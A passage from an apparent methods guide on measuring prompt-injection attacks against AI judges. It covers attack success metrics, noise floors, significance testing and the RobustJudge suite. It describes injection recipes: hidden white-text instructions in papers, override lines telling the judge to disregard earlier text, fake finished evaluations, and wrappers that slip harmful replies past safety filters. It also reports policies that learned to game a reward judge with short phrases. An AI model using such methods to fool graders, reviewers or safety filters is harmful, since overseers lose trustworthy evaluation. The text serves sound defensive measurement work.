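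A P-ASR of 20% could thus mean that the attack fools a sound judge fairly often, or that it barely affects an unreliable one. It would help to run the same test on the clean pairs and subtract that rate from the P-ASR. It would be better to keep only the pairs that the judge gets right in both orders without the attack, then report how many it gets wrong with the attack in one order and how many in both.

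Shi, Yuan and colleagues had already addressed part of this in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They report a baseline, which is how often the judge picks the attacker's answer before the attack. For one question, the baseline was 50% with Mistral-7B as the judge, and they warn that this makes the question easy for any attack. They also report how often the judge picks the attacked answer in both orders of presentation.

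The second figure can change the conclusion. When a handwritten sentence of self-praise was added to an answer, Mistral-7B chose that answer in 18.8% of comparisons on one set of questions, but in both orders for only 0.2% of pairs. If each pair ran once in each order, the attack must have won in just one order on about 37% of pairs (0.2 + 37.2 ÷ 2 = 18.8). This suggests position bias far more than a persuasive sentence. The researchers' own attack, an optimised string of words called JudgeDeceiver, won 93.2% of comparisons on the same questions and 86.6% of pairs in both orders.

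Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot use another definition in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025). They divide the number of verdicts that changed in the attacked answer's favour by the number of attempts, so an answer that would have won anyway doesn't count as a success. They list JudgeDeceiver with success rates of 22.8% and 24.1%, while Shi, Yuan and colleagues report 88% to 93.2%. The judges and the set-up also differ, so the definition may explain only part of the gap. Both papers call their figure "attack success rate", even though the numbers are not comparable.

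For judges that pick the best of several answers, Li, Xu and colleagues use ASR@1, the share of trials in which the attacked answer comes first among K candidates. A judge that picked at random would choose it 50% of the time with two candidates and 10% of the time with ten. ASR@1 can therefore fall as the list gets longer even if the judge is no better at resisting the attack. To find out whether a longer list protects the judge, a tester has to compare ASR@1 with how often the same answer comes first without the attack.

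### Higher scores without changed decisions

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, measured score inflation and changed decisions in the same experiment. They tested 15 attacks on 13 models acting as reviewers of scientific papers. Each attack was a passage in white one-point type at the foot of the last page, and it remained in the text when software converted the PDF to plain text. The model scored the paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, for a total out of 35. A total of 15 or less means some form of rejection, 16 to 20 is borderline, and 21 or more is at least a weak accept.

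Eight open models reviewed 200 documents: 125 rejected papers, 45 accepted papers and 30 conference templates that contain formatting advice and no research. Five proprietary models reviewed 50 of them, to save money. The table gives the average rise in the total score and the change in the share of documents accepted.

| Reviewer | Type of attack | Mean rise (out of 35) | Change in acceptances (percentage points) |
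|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grading framed as a logic puzzle | 0.34 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Grading framed as a logic puzzle | 1.84 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grading framed as a logic puzzle | 1.96 | +8.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Role-play with invented symbols | 2.54 | +13.04 |
| Mistral Small 22B | Disguised scoring instructions | 13.87 | +86.26 |

The same attack raised scores by almost the same amount on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only Gemini accepted more papers. None of the 15 attacks changed GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate, so a conference that used it only to accept or reject papers would not have seen the score inflation in that rate. The researchers attribute GPT-5-mini's inflated scores to compression from a larger model and call this effect a "safety tax".

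Acceptances can also rise sharply when average scores change little. Sahoo and colleagues call Qwen3-30B remarkably resilient because its average score changes mostly stayed between −0.82 and +2.25 points, yet one attack that uses deliberate misspellings raised its acceptance rate by 37.5 percentage points. This can happen if many papers sit just below the acceptance threshold, or if a few papers' scores rise by a lot.

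The comparison between GPT-5-mini and Gemini is based on few papers. The figures of 8.70% and 13.04% match 4 and 6 papers out of 46, which suggests that four of the 50 papers are missing from the comparison. With counts this small, some of the difference may come from the judge's variation between runs.

The abstract describes the largest figure, 86.26%, as a decision flip rate, but the table it comes from reports changes in the acceptance rate. These are net changes over all documents, so papers that lose acceptance offset papers that gain it. The share of originally unaccepted papers that became accepted must be at least as high, because the net change subtracts the losses and divides by the total number of documents. Not every new acceptance is an error, however. Templates and rejected papers make up 77.5% of the 200 documents, so unless many documents dropped out, a rise of 86.26 points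 must include some papers that the conference itself had accepted.

Averaging over attacks would hide such results, because several attacks backfired and an author who can choose the attack would avoid those. For example, claims of unanimous praise at earlier workshops lowered Falcon3-10B's scores by 4.07 points on average and its acceptance rate by 19.61 percentage points.

Sahoo and colleagues also offer a combined score, the Weighted Adversarial Vulnerability Score (WAVS), so that serious failures weigh more than small ones:

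WAVS = 0.2 × score rise + 0.4 × flip severity + 0.4 × risk

The score rise is the increase divided by 35, with falls counted as zero. Flip severity is 0.9 for a move from reject to accept, 0.4 for a move into or out of borderline, and 0.1 for a move between levels of the same decision. A jump from the lowest level to the highest gets 1. Risk is the score after the attack divided by 35, then multiplied by a weight for the type of document (1 for a template, 0.6 for a rejected paper, 0.1 for an accepted one). A rejected paper that goes from 15 to 21 therefore gets 0.034 + 0.36 + 0.144, or about 0.54.

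The risk term has the same defect as P-ASR because it uses the score after the attack without comparing it with the clean score. A lenient judge that gives a rejected paper 20 points both before and after the attack gets a vulnerability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 20 ÷ 35 = 0.14, although the attack had no effect. The researchers also chose the weights, and different weights could change how the models rank. WAVS can help sort results, but a reader needs its three components to know what went wrong.

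### Which measure suits which use

An attack matters on a leaderboard if it can move a model past its rivals. If the ranking uses average scores, the tester should measure mean inflation and compare it with the gaps between models. The best null model on MT-Bench finished 0.59 points ahead of the best verified model, so inflation of 0.8 points, as on judge X, could reorder the top of a similar leaderboard without any single answer's score changing much. If the ranking uses pairwise wins, the tester should measure the change in win rate from the clean test, with the answers shown in both orders.

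For a judge used as a pass/fail gate, testers should measure how often an attack flips a fail to a pass at the real pass mark. The test set should include many answers that fall just short of that mark, because a small score increase can make them pass. Judge X seems perfectly safe when tested on answers that start at 3, but it fails on 80% of answers that start at 5. Mean inflation is a useful warning sign, but relying on it alone could lead a tester to reject GPT-5-mini and approve Qwen3-30B.

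When a yes/no judge supplies the reward in training, the false positive rate of the most effective string matters more than the average, because the model being trained needs only one reliable string to exploit. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when the model's replies in one of their training runs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Most were phrases that announce a solution and then stop, yet the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. In their later tests on multi-subject questions, that judge accepted such English phrases about 70% of the time.

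Li, Wu and Liu saw a similar collapse in 5 of 10 training runs on one set of mathematics problems and 3 of 10 on an easier set. They saw none when they used a judge trained to resist their strings. With so few runs, the difference between three and none could easily be chance. If the reward is a score rather than a yes or no, average score inflation also matters, because training can exploit even a small rise.

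Operators of a safety filter should measure flip rates in both directions, for harmful messages that it lets through and for harmless ones that it blocks. They should also count total misses, because a harmful reply that gets through does the same harm whether or not the filter would have missed it without the attack. When Zhou and colleagues put a false claim about a university course in front of harmful replies, Llama Guard 4 had a flip rate of 12.3%, compared with 19.9% for GPT-4o-mini with the wrapper that worked best against it. But Llama Guard 4 had missed more replies before the attack. In total, it let through 56 of the 300 harmful replies (18.7%) and GPT-4o-mini let through 65 (21.7%), a smaller gap than the one between their flip rates.

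When a judge grades safety tests instead of filtering messages, the net change is what matters, because the published result reflects only the total, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Adding the course wrapper to all 300 replies would lower the jailbreak rate reported by Llama Guard 4 from 92.3% to 81.3%, even though the harmful content of the replies would be the same.

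## Telling manipulation apart from the judge's own noise

A judge can give two different verdicts on the same text even without an attack. If a tester scores 300 replies once as they are and once with a wrapper, some of the verdicts that change would have changed anyway. The tester needs to know roughly how many before attributing the rest to the wrapper.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same verdict

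A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. On most commercial services, the same prompt occasionally produces a different verdict even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token and the verdict should stay the same.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the variation comes mainly from batch size, which changes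 with server load (Willison (2025) quotes the key passage). The same batch gives the same output each time, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, but users can't choose which batch their request lands in.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026) ran a small open model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens had almost equal scores. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the changes.

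A judge that answers in one word is therefore at risk mainly on borderline cases, where "safe" and "unsafe" score about the same. A judge that writes out its reasoning first has more chances to diverge, since one changed token can alter everything after it. Without the researchers' remedy, 53.8% of the model's solutions to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two conditions, though many of those differences may not have affected the final answer.

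Noise can also depend on text length. In another test, using a batch size of eight slightly changed the gap between the top two tokens at 53.5% of steps in texts of 384 tokens, but at no steps in texts of 512. A wrapper makes the text longer, so the noise measured on bare replies may not match the noise on wrapped ones.

People who run a judge on their own hardware can remove this variation if they accept lower throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines' modified software gave identical output in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that a later version cut the overhead to about 34%. Testers who reach the judge through a commercial service usually have to measure the noise instead.

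### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often the judge's verdict changes on identical input. To measure it, the tester submits each unmodified item several times, with the same prompt and settings, and counts the items whose verdicts differ. Response caching has to be off, because otherwise the service may return the first verdict again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend at least three runs at temperature 0.

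Papers count disagreements in different ways. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of giving the wrong verdict each time it evaluates an item.

| What the tester counts | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Three verdicts that are not all the same | 27% |
| Two verdicts that differ | 18% |
| Runs that depart from the usual verdict | 10% |
| A correct verdict followed by a wrong one | 9% |

Zhou and colleagues use the first measure for their noise floor, but their flip rate counts only correct verdicts that become wrong, as in the last row. If the runs are independent, the three-to-one ratio holds for any error rate. For a judge that is usually right, noise alone should therefore produce a flip rate of about a third of the noise floor.

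Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured judges' noise without an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. The rate varied widely between pairs, averaging 2.9% for 14 of them and 23.6% for the other 15. At temperature 0, with ten runs per pair, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

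These figures probably overstate the noise in a typical robustness test, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which are harder to separate than a good answer and a bad one. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so position bias may explain part of the variation at temperature 0, which Yagubyan attributes to the service's hardware and batching.

Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges repeatedly at temperature 0, with caching off. Mean test–retest reliability, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on a harder benchmark. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges in the wider study. Similarly, the keyword matcher that Zhou and colleagues fooled on every refusal has no noise at all. Low noise is therefore no evidence that a judge resists manipulation.

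Scores vary between runs too. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation per item was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. In Yagubyan's test at temperature 1, the figure was about 0.60 points on a ten-point scale. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points (0.60 × √2), so a one-point rise on one answer could easily be noise. Averaging over 100 answers reduces the margin of error from this noise to about 0.17 points, so a mean inflation of half a point would be easy to detect.

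Repeating a judgment cannot correct a judge's consistent errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the temperature setting accounted for 38–100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. The judges' average severity hardly changed with temperature, so more repeats only made the estimate of a biased score more precise.

### Do the verdicts move in one direction?

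Zhou and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0 and counted how many verdicts changed in each direction when they added a wrapper, including verdicts that were originally wrong. With the short refusal as the wrapper, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 of its verdicts on the 300 harmful replies to "safe" and 2 to "unsafe".

If the wrapper had no effect, the two directions should come out about even. A reply with a 10% chance of a "safe" verdict on each run has a 9% chance of going from "unsafe" to "safe" and the same chance of going from "safe" to "unsafe". The exact McNemar test builds on this symmetry. It ignores the 240 verdicts that stayed the same and treats the 60 that changed as coin tosses:

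p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] ÷ 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of changed verdicts, m is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result, p, is the probability of a split at least this uneven if both directions were equally likely. For 58 against 2, p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a wrapper that adds ethical hedging, the split on GPT-4o-mini was 14 against 5, which gives p = 0.064. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, although the wrapper's flip rate was 4.8%.

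A significant result can also come from the judge correcting its mistakes. With a disclaimer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict to "unsafe" on 10 harmful replies it had missed and changed none to "safe" (p = 0.002).

Testing nine wrappers on each judge makes a false alarm more likely. With nine independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The Holm correction keeps this chance at 5% or below. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by nine, the second by eight and so on. If a corrected value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. On Llama Guard 4, the ethical hedging wrapper moved 10 verdicts to "safe" and 1 to "unsafe", for a p-value of 0.012. This was the fourth smallest of nine, so the correction multiplied it by six, to 0.070, and it was no longer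 significant. The p-value for the main GPT-4o-mini result remains well below 0.05 after correction.

As a second check, the researchers compared how many replies had their verdicts flipped by a wrapper with how many got inconsistent verdicts when the judge scored the bare version repeatedly. The two checks give different results for ethical hedging on GPT-4o-mini. This wrapper flipped the verdicts on 14 replies, none of which had got inconsistent verdicts when bare, and the difference is significant even after correction (p = 0.001). The wrapper evidently changes verdicts more than repeated scoring does, but it also corrected the verdicts on 5 of the 9 harmful replies that the judge had missed. Zhou and colleagues reasonably call the evidence for this wrapper suggestive.

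They also give each flip rate a bootstrap interval. To compute it, they draw replies at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the flip rate. They repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the 19.9% flip rate on GPT-4o-mini, the interval runs from 15.0% to 24.0%, far above the noise floor of 0.5%.

That interval accounts for chance in which replies were chosen, but it applies only to a similar mix of replies. The wrapper flipped 39% of the correct verdicts on replies from the open model Vicuna-13B, but only 8% of those on replies from GPT-4. With replies from GPT-4 alone, the headline figure would have been less than half as large.

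### Repeating the attack

Even a very lopsided count has two possible explanations. The wrapper may consistently mislead the judge, or it may turn clear cases into borderline ones, where the verdict is largely random. Borderline cases would also produce a lopsided count, because nearly all the verdicts start as "unsafe" and can change only to "safe".

To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues had the judges score the wrapped replies three times. GPT-4o-mini became much less consistent: its three verdicts differed on 10.0% of the replies with the refusal in front, compared with 0.5% of bare replies. But taking the majority of the three verdicts lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, and 14.4% of the replies flipped all three times. Most of the effect is therefore consistent error, which voting cannot remove. Llama Guard 4 was steadier. The false claim about a university course flipped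 12.3% of its correct verdicts in a single scoring and 11.9% in all three repeats.

An attacker who can resubmit a reply also benefits from the inconsistent verdicts. Adding the 10.0% to the 14.4% suggests that about 24% of the harmful replies would get past GPT-4o-mini at least once in three tries.

Three runs may not be enough to settle a close case. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took about 3 runs, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs.

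The next table compares each judge's noise with its highest flip rate under any of the nine wrappers. The third column shows the flip rate to expect from noise alone, which is a third of the noise floor.

| Judge | Noise floor | Flip rate expected from noise | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 0.2% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% (wrapped replies) | 0.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
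| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

DeepSeek-Chat's noise floor is higher than any of its flip rates, so Zhou and colleagues conclude from its flips only that the judge is noisy. Their rule is stricter than it looks, since noise alone would explain a flip rate of about 1.6%, not 4.8%. The course claim moved 10 of DeepSeek's verdicts to "safe" and 2 to "unsafe". If the noise on harmful replies matches the overall rate, noise alone would move about five verdicts each way. The imbalance hints at a real effect, but its p-value rises from 0.039 to 0.347 after the Holm correction. Their conclusion holds, although a larger test might well find that the course claim works on DeepSeek too.

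The highest flip rates of the last three judges in the table also exceed what noise would produce on average. But each is the largest of nine results and is based on only a few flips, and none of these results shows a significant shift towards the wrong verdict after correction.

### Small samples

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four wrappers on judges that had to recognise harmful replies. With Qwen2.5-3B, at least one wrapper flipped every correct verdict, but there were only 16 such verdicts.

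With 16 flips out of 16, the usual formula for an interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n), gives a margin of zero. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because every resample contains only flips. The exact method, known as Clopper–Pearson, finds the lowest true rate at which the result is still plausible. If the true rate is r, the chance of 16 flips out of 16 is r¹⁶, which equals 2.5% when r is 0.794, so the 95% interval runs from 79% to 100%. For the most effective single wrapper, which flipped 14 of the 16, the interval runs from 62% to 98%.

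Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on simulated data. With 100 items, 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval, available in standard software, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For a result of 16 out of 16, the Wilson interval starts at 81%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also ran simulations and advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

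A small sample can make a judge seem more resistant than it is, as well as less. The refusal wrapper flipped none of GPT-4o-mini's 17 correct verdicts on replies about malware and hacking, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges are most reliable on content that resembles code. But the upper limit of the exact confidence interval for 0 out of 17 is 19.5%, almost the same as the judge's average flip rate of 19.9%. Ruling out a flip rate above 1% at the same confidence level would require about 370 correct clean verdicts with no flips.

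Qwen2.5-3B had so few correct verdicts because it missed 94% of the harmful replies before any attack. For anyone thinking of using it, this poor clean accuracy matters far more than the exact flip rate.

### When one success out of several attempts is enough

When an attack counts as successful if any of several attempts flips the verdict, each added attempt is another chance for a random flip. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a random flip, the chance of at least one in six attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A tester who reports that at least one of six wrappers worked on 26% of items may therefore have measured only noise.

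In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point about jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They criticise a study for comparing a method that had 392 tries per request with one that had a single try, because even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. When they sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, at least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge.

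The judge's ordinary mistakes accumulate in the same way when it grades jailbreak tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack called Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request and succeeds if the judge marks even one reply as harmful. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported jailbreak rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for replies that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful.

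The fair baseline for six wrappers is the share of items where at least one of six extra scorings of the bare reply differs from the first verdict. Measuring this share is safer than calculating it with the formula, because noise tends to fall on the same few borderline items. If one item in ten flips half the time and the rest never flip, the average chance of a flip is still 5% per attempt, but only about 10% of items flip at least once in six attempts.

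Real manipulation also flips more verdicts when an attacker makes several attempts. With Phi-3.5-mini as the judge, 57.1% of 175 correct verdicts flipped under at least one of Gao's four wrappers, compared with 41.1% under the most effective single wrapper.

### The minimum to report

A reader can check a claim of manipulation, or of resistance to it, if the report includes:

- the sample size behind each rate, as counts such as "58 of 291", with the number of verdicts that moved the other way;
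- the judge's clean accuracy on the same items;
- the number of repeats on both bare and manipulated text, the temperature, whether caching was off, and how the tester counted disagreements;
- a 95% interval for each rate and the method used to calculate it, which should be Wilson or exact for small samples;
- the number of attacks tried, including any the tester dropped, and whether success means one chosen attack or any of them.

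Alternating bare and manipulated items within the same session also helps. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update their models without notice, so a tester who scores all the bare items one week and all the manipulated ones the next could mistake the effect of an update for a successful attack.

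## Running a fixed set of attacks

Once a tester has labelled answers, a measure and an estimate of the noise, the simplest way to choose attacks is to fix a list in advance and run all of it on every judge in every test. Li, Xu and colleagues built RobustJudge for this purpose. They released it in June 2025 and have revised it since. The attacks, defences and models it covers changed between versions, as did some of the findings. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise an earlier version with 15 attacks, 7 defences and 12 models. The results below come from the revised version, which includes GPT-5, unless noted otherwise.

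### From attack to verdict

RobustJudge covers eight tasks. Two are text tasks (translation and summarisation), three are code tasks (writing code, translating it between programming languages and describing it in words), and three test reasoning or knowledge (logic puzzles, competition mathematics and professional knowledge). A tester can independently swap the attack, the optional defence, the judge with its template, and the measures.

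Each item starts with a question, a reference answer and the deliberately poor answer that OpenChat-3.5 wrote. It then goes through these steps:

1. The judge scores the poor answer as it stands, which gives the clean score.
2. The attack adds text to the poor answer, rewrites it or replaces it.
3. If the test includes a defence, the defence checks the attacked answer or changes how the judge receives it.
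4. The framework puts the attacked answer into the template, and the judge scores it again.
5. In the pairwise test, the judge compares the attacked answer with the reference, once in each order.
6. The framework reads the score or choice out of the judge's reply and calculates the measures. ASR is the share of answers whose score rose by more than their content improved, and P-ASR is the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to choose the reference.

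Each attack therefore takes three judge calls per item, one for the score and two for the comparisons. Running all 15 attacks on all 2,088 items would take 93,960 calls for a single judge, plus 2,088 for the clean scores. These counts exclude the queries some attacks make while searching for a good text.

The last step needs a rule for replies that contain no verdict. An attack may make the judge ramble or answer a different question. Because the judge did not choose the reference, P-ASR can count the attack as a success even though the judge never preferred the attacked answer. The attacker may gain nothing from this on a leaderboard, because the operator would probably discard the reply or rerun the comparison. Reporting replies without a verdict separately avoids this problem.

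### Eight attacks written by hand

Eight of the 15 attacks follow simple recipes and need no search:

- Three inject an instruction to give a good verdict. One states it outright, one puts special characters such as line breaks in front so that it looks separate from the answer, and one also tells the judge to disregard what came before.
- One imitates a finished evaluation, so that the judge may take its real task as done and treat the next lines as a new one.
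- The combined attack stacks the special characters, the instruction to disregard earlier text and the imitation of a finished evaluation in a single submission.
- One adds fake reasoning, a made-up line of argument that leads to a high mark.
- One submits an empty answer.
- One repeats the answer to make it longer.

The first five are instruction attacks. Fake reasoning and repetition are content attacks. The empty answer hardly counts as an attack, but it's useful for checking whether a judge gives credit when there is nothing to grade.

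Imitating a finished evaluation exploits the same weakness as the null model did on AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge has to work out where the submission ends, and both attacks include text that misleads it. Zheng and colleagues wrote the null model's reply for one specific template, whereas RobustJudge's imitation is generic. If attackers can see the judge's template, a tester should add an imitation written for it.

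### Seven attacks that search

The other seven attacks try many candidate texts and keep the ones that work best. They differ mainly in the feedback that guides the search.

| Method | What it changes | Feedback it uses |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the answer, one attempt after another | The score each attempt receives |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but several rewrites branch off from each attempt | The scores, which also decide which branches to drop |
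| AdvEval | A second language model rewrites the answer | The gap between the judge's score and the scores of other evaluators that stand in for human opinion |
| Random search, from the null-model study | Part of a fixed reply | Whether a random change made a win more likely |
| Greedy vocabulary search, from the work of Raina and colleagues | A short phrase, built one word at a time | The average score that each candidate word produces |
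| AutoDAN | A population of readable texts, which it mixes and mutates | The probability that a model gives to the wanted output |
| GCG | A string of tokens, often unreadable | Gradients, which estimate how swapping a token would change that probability |

PAIR and TAP need only black-box access, because a score is enough to guide them. GCG needs white-box access, and so does AutoDAN in its usual form. The developers of most commercial judges don't release the weights, so an attacker who wants to use GCG has to run it on another model and hope that the resulting text also works on the judge. When RobustJudge optimises an attack on another model, it likewise transfers the result to the judge under test.

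What "fixed" means depends on the attack. Handwritten instructions and strings that GCG found on another model are fixed text, so every judge receives the same words. PAIR is adaptive if it uses scores from the judge under test, because it then produces different text for each judge. In that case, only the procedure and the maximum number of attempts stay fixed, and a comparison between two judges is fair only if that maximum is the same for both.

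### What the combined attack's scores mean

The combined attack was the strongest on all four judges in the main comparison, with an overall ASR of 94.55% and a P-ASR of 51.06%. It consists of a few lines that anyone could write, yet it did better than methods that need another model's weights and a lot of computing. White-box searches and the vocabulary search transferred poorly within their budgets.

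ASR can count an attack as successful even if the judge's score didn't change, as long as the content score fell. The combined attack adds more foreign text than the single instructions do, which will usually lower the content score unless the tester removes that text before measuring similarity. The combined attack's lead in ASR may therefore be partly an artefact. P-ASR doesn't have this flaw because it makes no content adjustment.

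But P-ASR doesn't separate pairs that the reference loses in both orders from pairs that it loses in only one. Still, the number sets limits on each. If b is the share of pairs lost in both orders and o the share lost in just one, then

P-ASR = b + o ÷ 2

Because b and o can't add up to more than 1, b must be at least 2 × P-ASR − 1. It also can't be higher than P-ASR. RobustJudge's figures therefore give the following ranges for b.

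| Result | P-ASR | Pairs lost in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Combined attack, overall | 51.06% | 2.1% to 51.1% |
| Code summarisation | 74.0% | 48.0% to 74.0% |
| Reasoning, mathematics and knowledge | about 28% to 31% | 0% to about 28–31% |

The overall figure for the combined attack could therefore come from either of two very different judges. One prefers the attacked answer in both orders on half of the pairs. The other picks whichever answer comes first on nearly all of them, perhaps because the injected text has left it unable to compare the answers. An operator would have reason to distrust both judges, though the first would be much more useful to an attacker.

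In the earlier version of RobustJudge, according to Al Masoud and colleagues, the combined attack reached an ASR of 100% on OpenChat-3.5, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, while PAIR reached 100% on Qwen-2.5-7B and 90% on Llama-3.1-8B. Both attacks reached about 70% on GPT-4o. The two attacks therefore tied on at least one judge in that version, but the combined attack leads on all four judges in the revised version's main comparison. Anyone quoting a ranking of attacks from RobustJudge should say which version it comes from.

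If an attack succeeds on every item with three judges, the results can't show which judge is the most robust, although the judges may differ a lot under a weaker attack. A suite therefore needs some attacks of moderate strength.

### Why some tasks look safer

P-ASR varied widely by task, from about 28–31% for reasoning, mathematics and knowledge to 74.0% for code summarisation. (The paper's task numbers differ between tables, so readers should match these figures by task name.) Text tasks such as translation were also much easier to attack than mathematics or logic in the earlier version. Al Masoud and colleagues explain that attacks on text tasks can exploit surface features of language and need not make sense as an argument. Code summarisation fits this account because the answer describes code in ordinary language.

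The figures can't rule out a simpler explanation. A capable judge can often work out whether a mathematics answer is right, but the quality of a summary is a matter of degree. The judge may therefore be less confident in the verdict it gives a summary without the attack, and easier to sway. If so, the attack isn't exploiting language at all, and any task with close calls would be just as vulnerable.

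The quality of the references may also matter. If the reference description of some code is a programmer's terse comment, a judge may prefer a longer and more fluent description, even one that OpenChat-3.5 wrote to be poor. The judge would then fail to choose the reference on many pairs without any attack, so the 74.0% could include a good deal of ordinary disagreement about what makes a good summary. At the low end of the range, a judge that the attacks never persuaded could still reach 28–31% by giving contradictory verdicts on 56–62% of pairs when the order changes. Running the clean pairs for each task in both orders would separate these possibilities and would take only two extra calls per item.

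Until someone does that, it is safest to use the task results to decide where to test next. They don't show that a judge is safe to use for grading mathematics, since Zhao and colleagues, and Li, Wu and Liu, fooled yes/no judges of mathematics answers with very short strings.

Because tasks differ, any overall score also depends on how they are weighted. Translation makes up 600 of the 2,088 items, so it counts for 29% of an average over items but 12.5% of an average over the eight tasks. The choice of average could change which of two judges ranks higher. A school that wants a judge to mark essays has little use for either average and should look at the scores on the tasks most like essay marking.

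### Why simple attacks can beat elaborate ones

The white-box search methods in RobustJudge performed poorly, but results from other studies suggest that this was due more to how they were used than to the limits of search.

JudgeDeceiver, the optimised attack by Shi, Yuan and colleagues, is the clearest counterexample. They ran the search on the judge under test, and Al Masoud and colleagues put its average success rate at 89–99% across four open models and two benchmarks. The best handwritten attack peaked at roughly 40%. JudgeDeceiver also did better than GCG and AutoDAN, which suggests that the goal of the search matters as well as access to the judge. GCG and AutoDAN were developed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, whereas JudgeDeceiver was designed for judges. Its search looks for text that pushes the judge towards the wanted verdict, works wherever the answer appears in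 the list, and reads naturally.

Poor transfer is the other likely cause. The survey cites a study of the Emoji Attack, in which a chatbot follows an instruction to scatter emojis through its own harmful reply before a judge sees it. The study found that GCG's strings failed on models other than the one they were optimised for. These unreadable strings exploit quirks specific to one network, whereas an instruction in plain English relies on training to follow instructions, which most judges have had.

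But even attacks found by vocabulary search sometimes transfer. Raina and colleagues used a small model, FlanT5-3B, to build phrases of as few as four words, and Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 then consistently gave top marks to texts containing them. RobustJudge got poor results from a method of the same type, perhaps because its search was too short or because the phrases suited the wrong template or an older generation of judges. The final success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

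A low success rate can mean that an attack string transferred poorly to the judge under test, or that the search for the string stopped too early. A tester can distinguish these by also reporting how often the string fools its source model, the one used to produce it. Suppose a string fools the judge on 20% of items. If it fools the source model on 90%, the search worked but the string transferred poorly. If it fools the source model on only 25%, the search probably stopped too early, and a larger budget might change the result. The tester can also plot success rate against the number of attempts. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the measured rate is only a minimum for what the attack could achieve.

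In Maloyan and Namiot's results, as Al Masoud and colleagues summarise them, neither simple nor complex attacks were consistently better. A direct instruction beat the more elaborate Complex Word Bombardment on every model tested. The highest success rate, 73.8% on Gemma-3-4B, came from an evolutionary search, which Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes as a mix of changes to individual tokens and paraphrasing. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, the best result was 67.7%, from contextual misdirection, which is not a search method.

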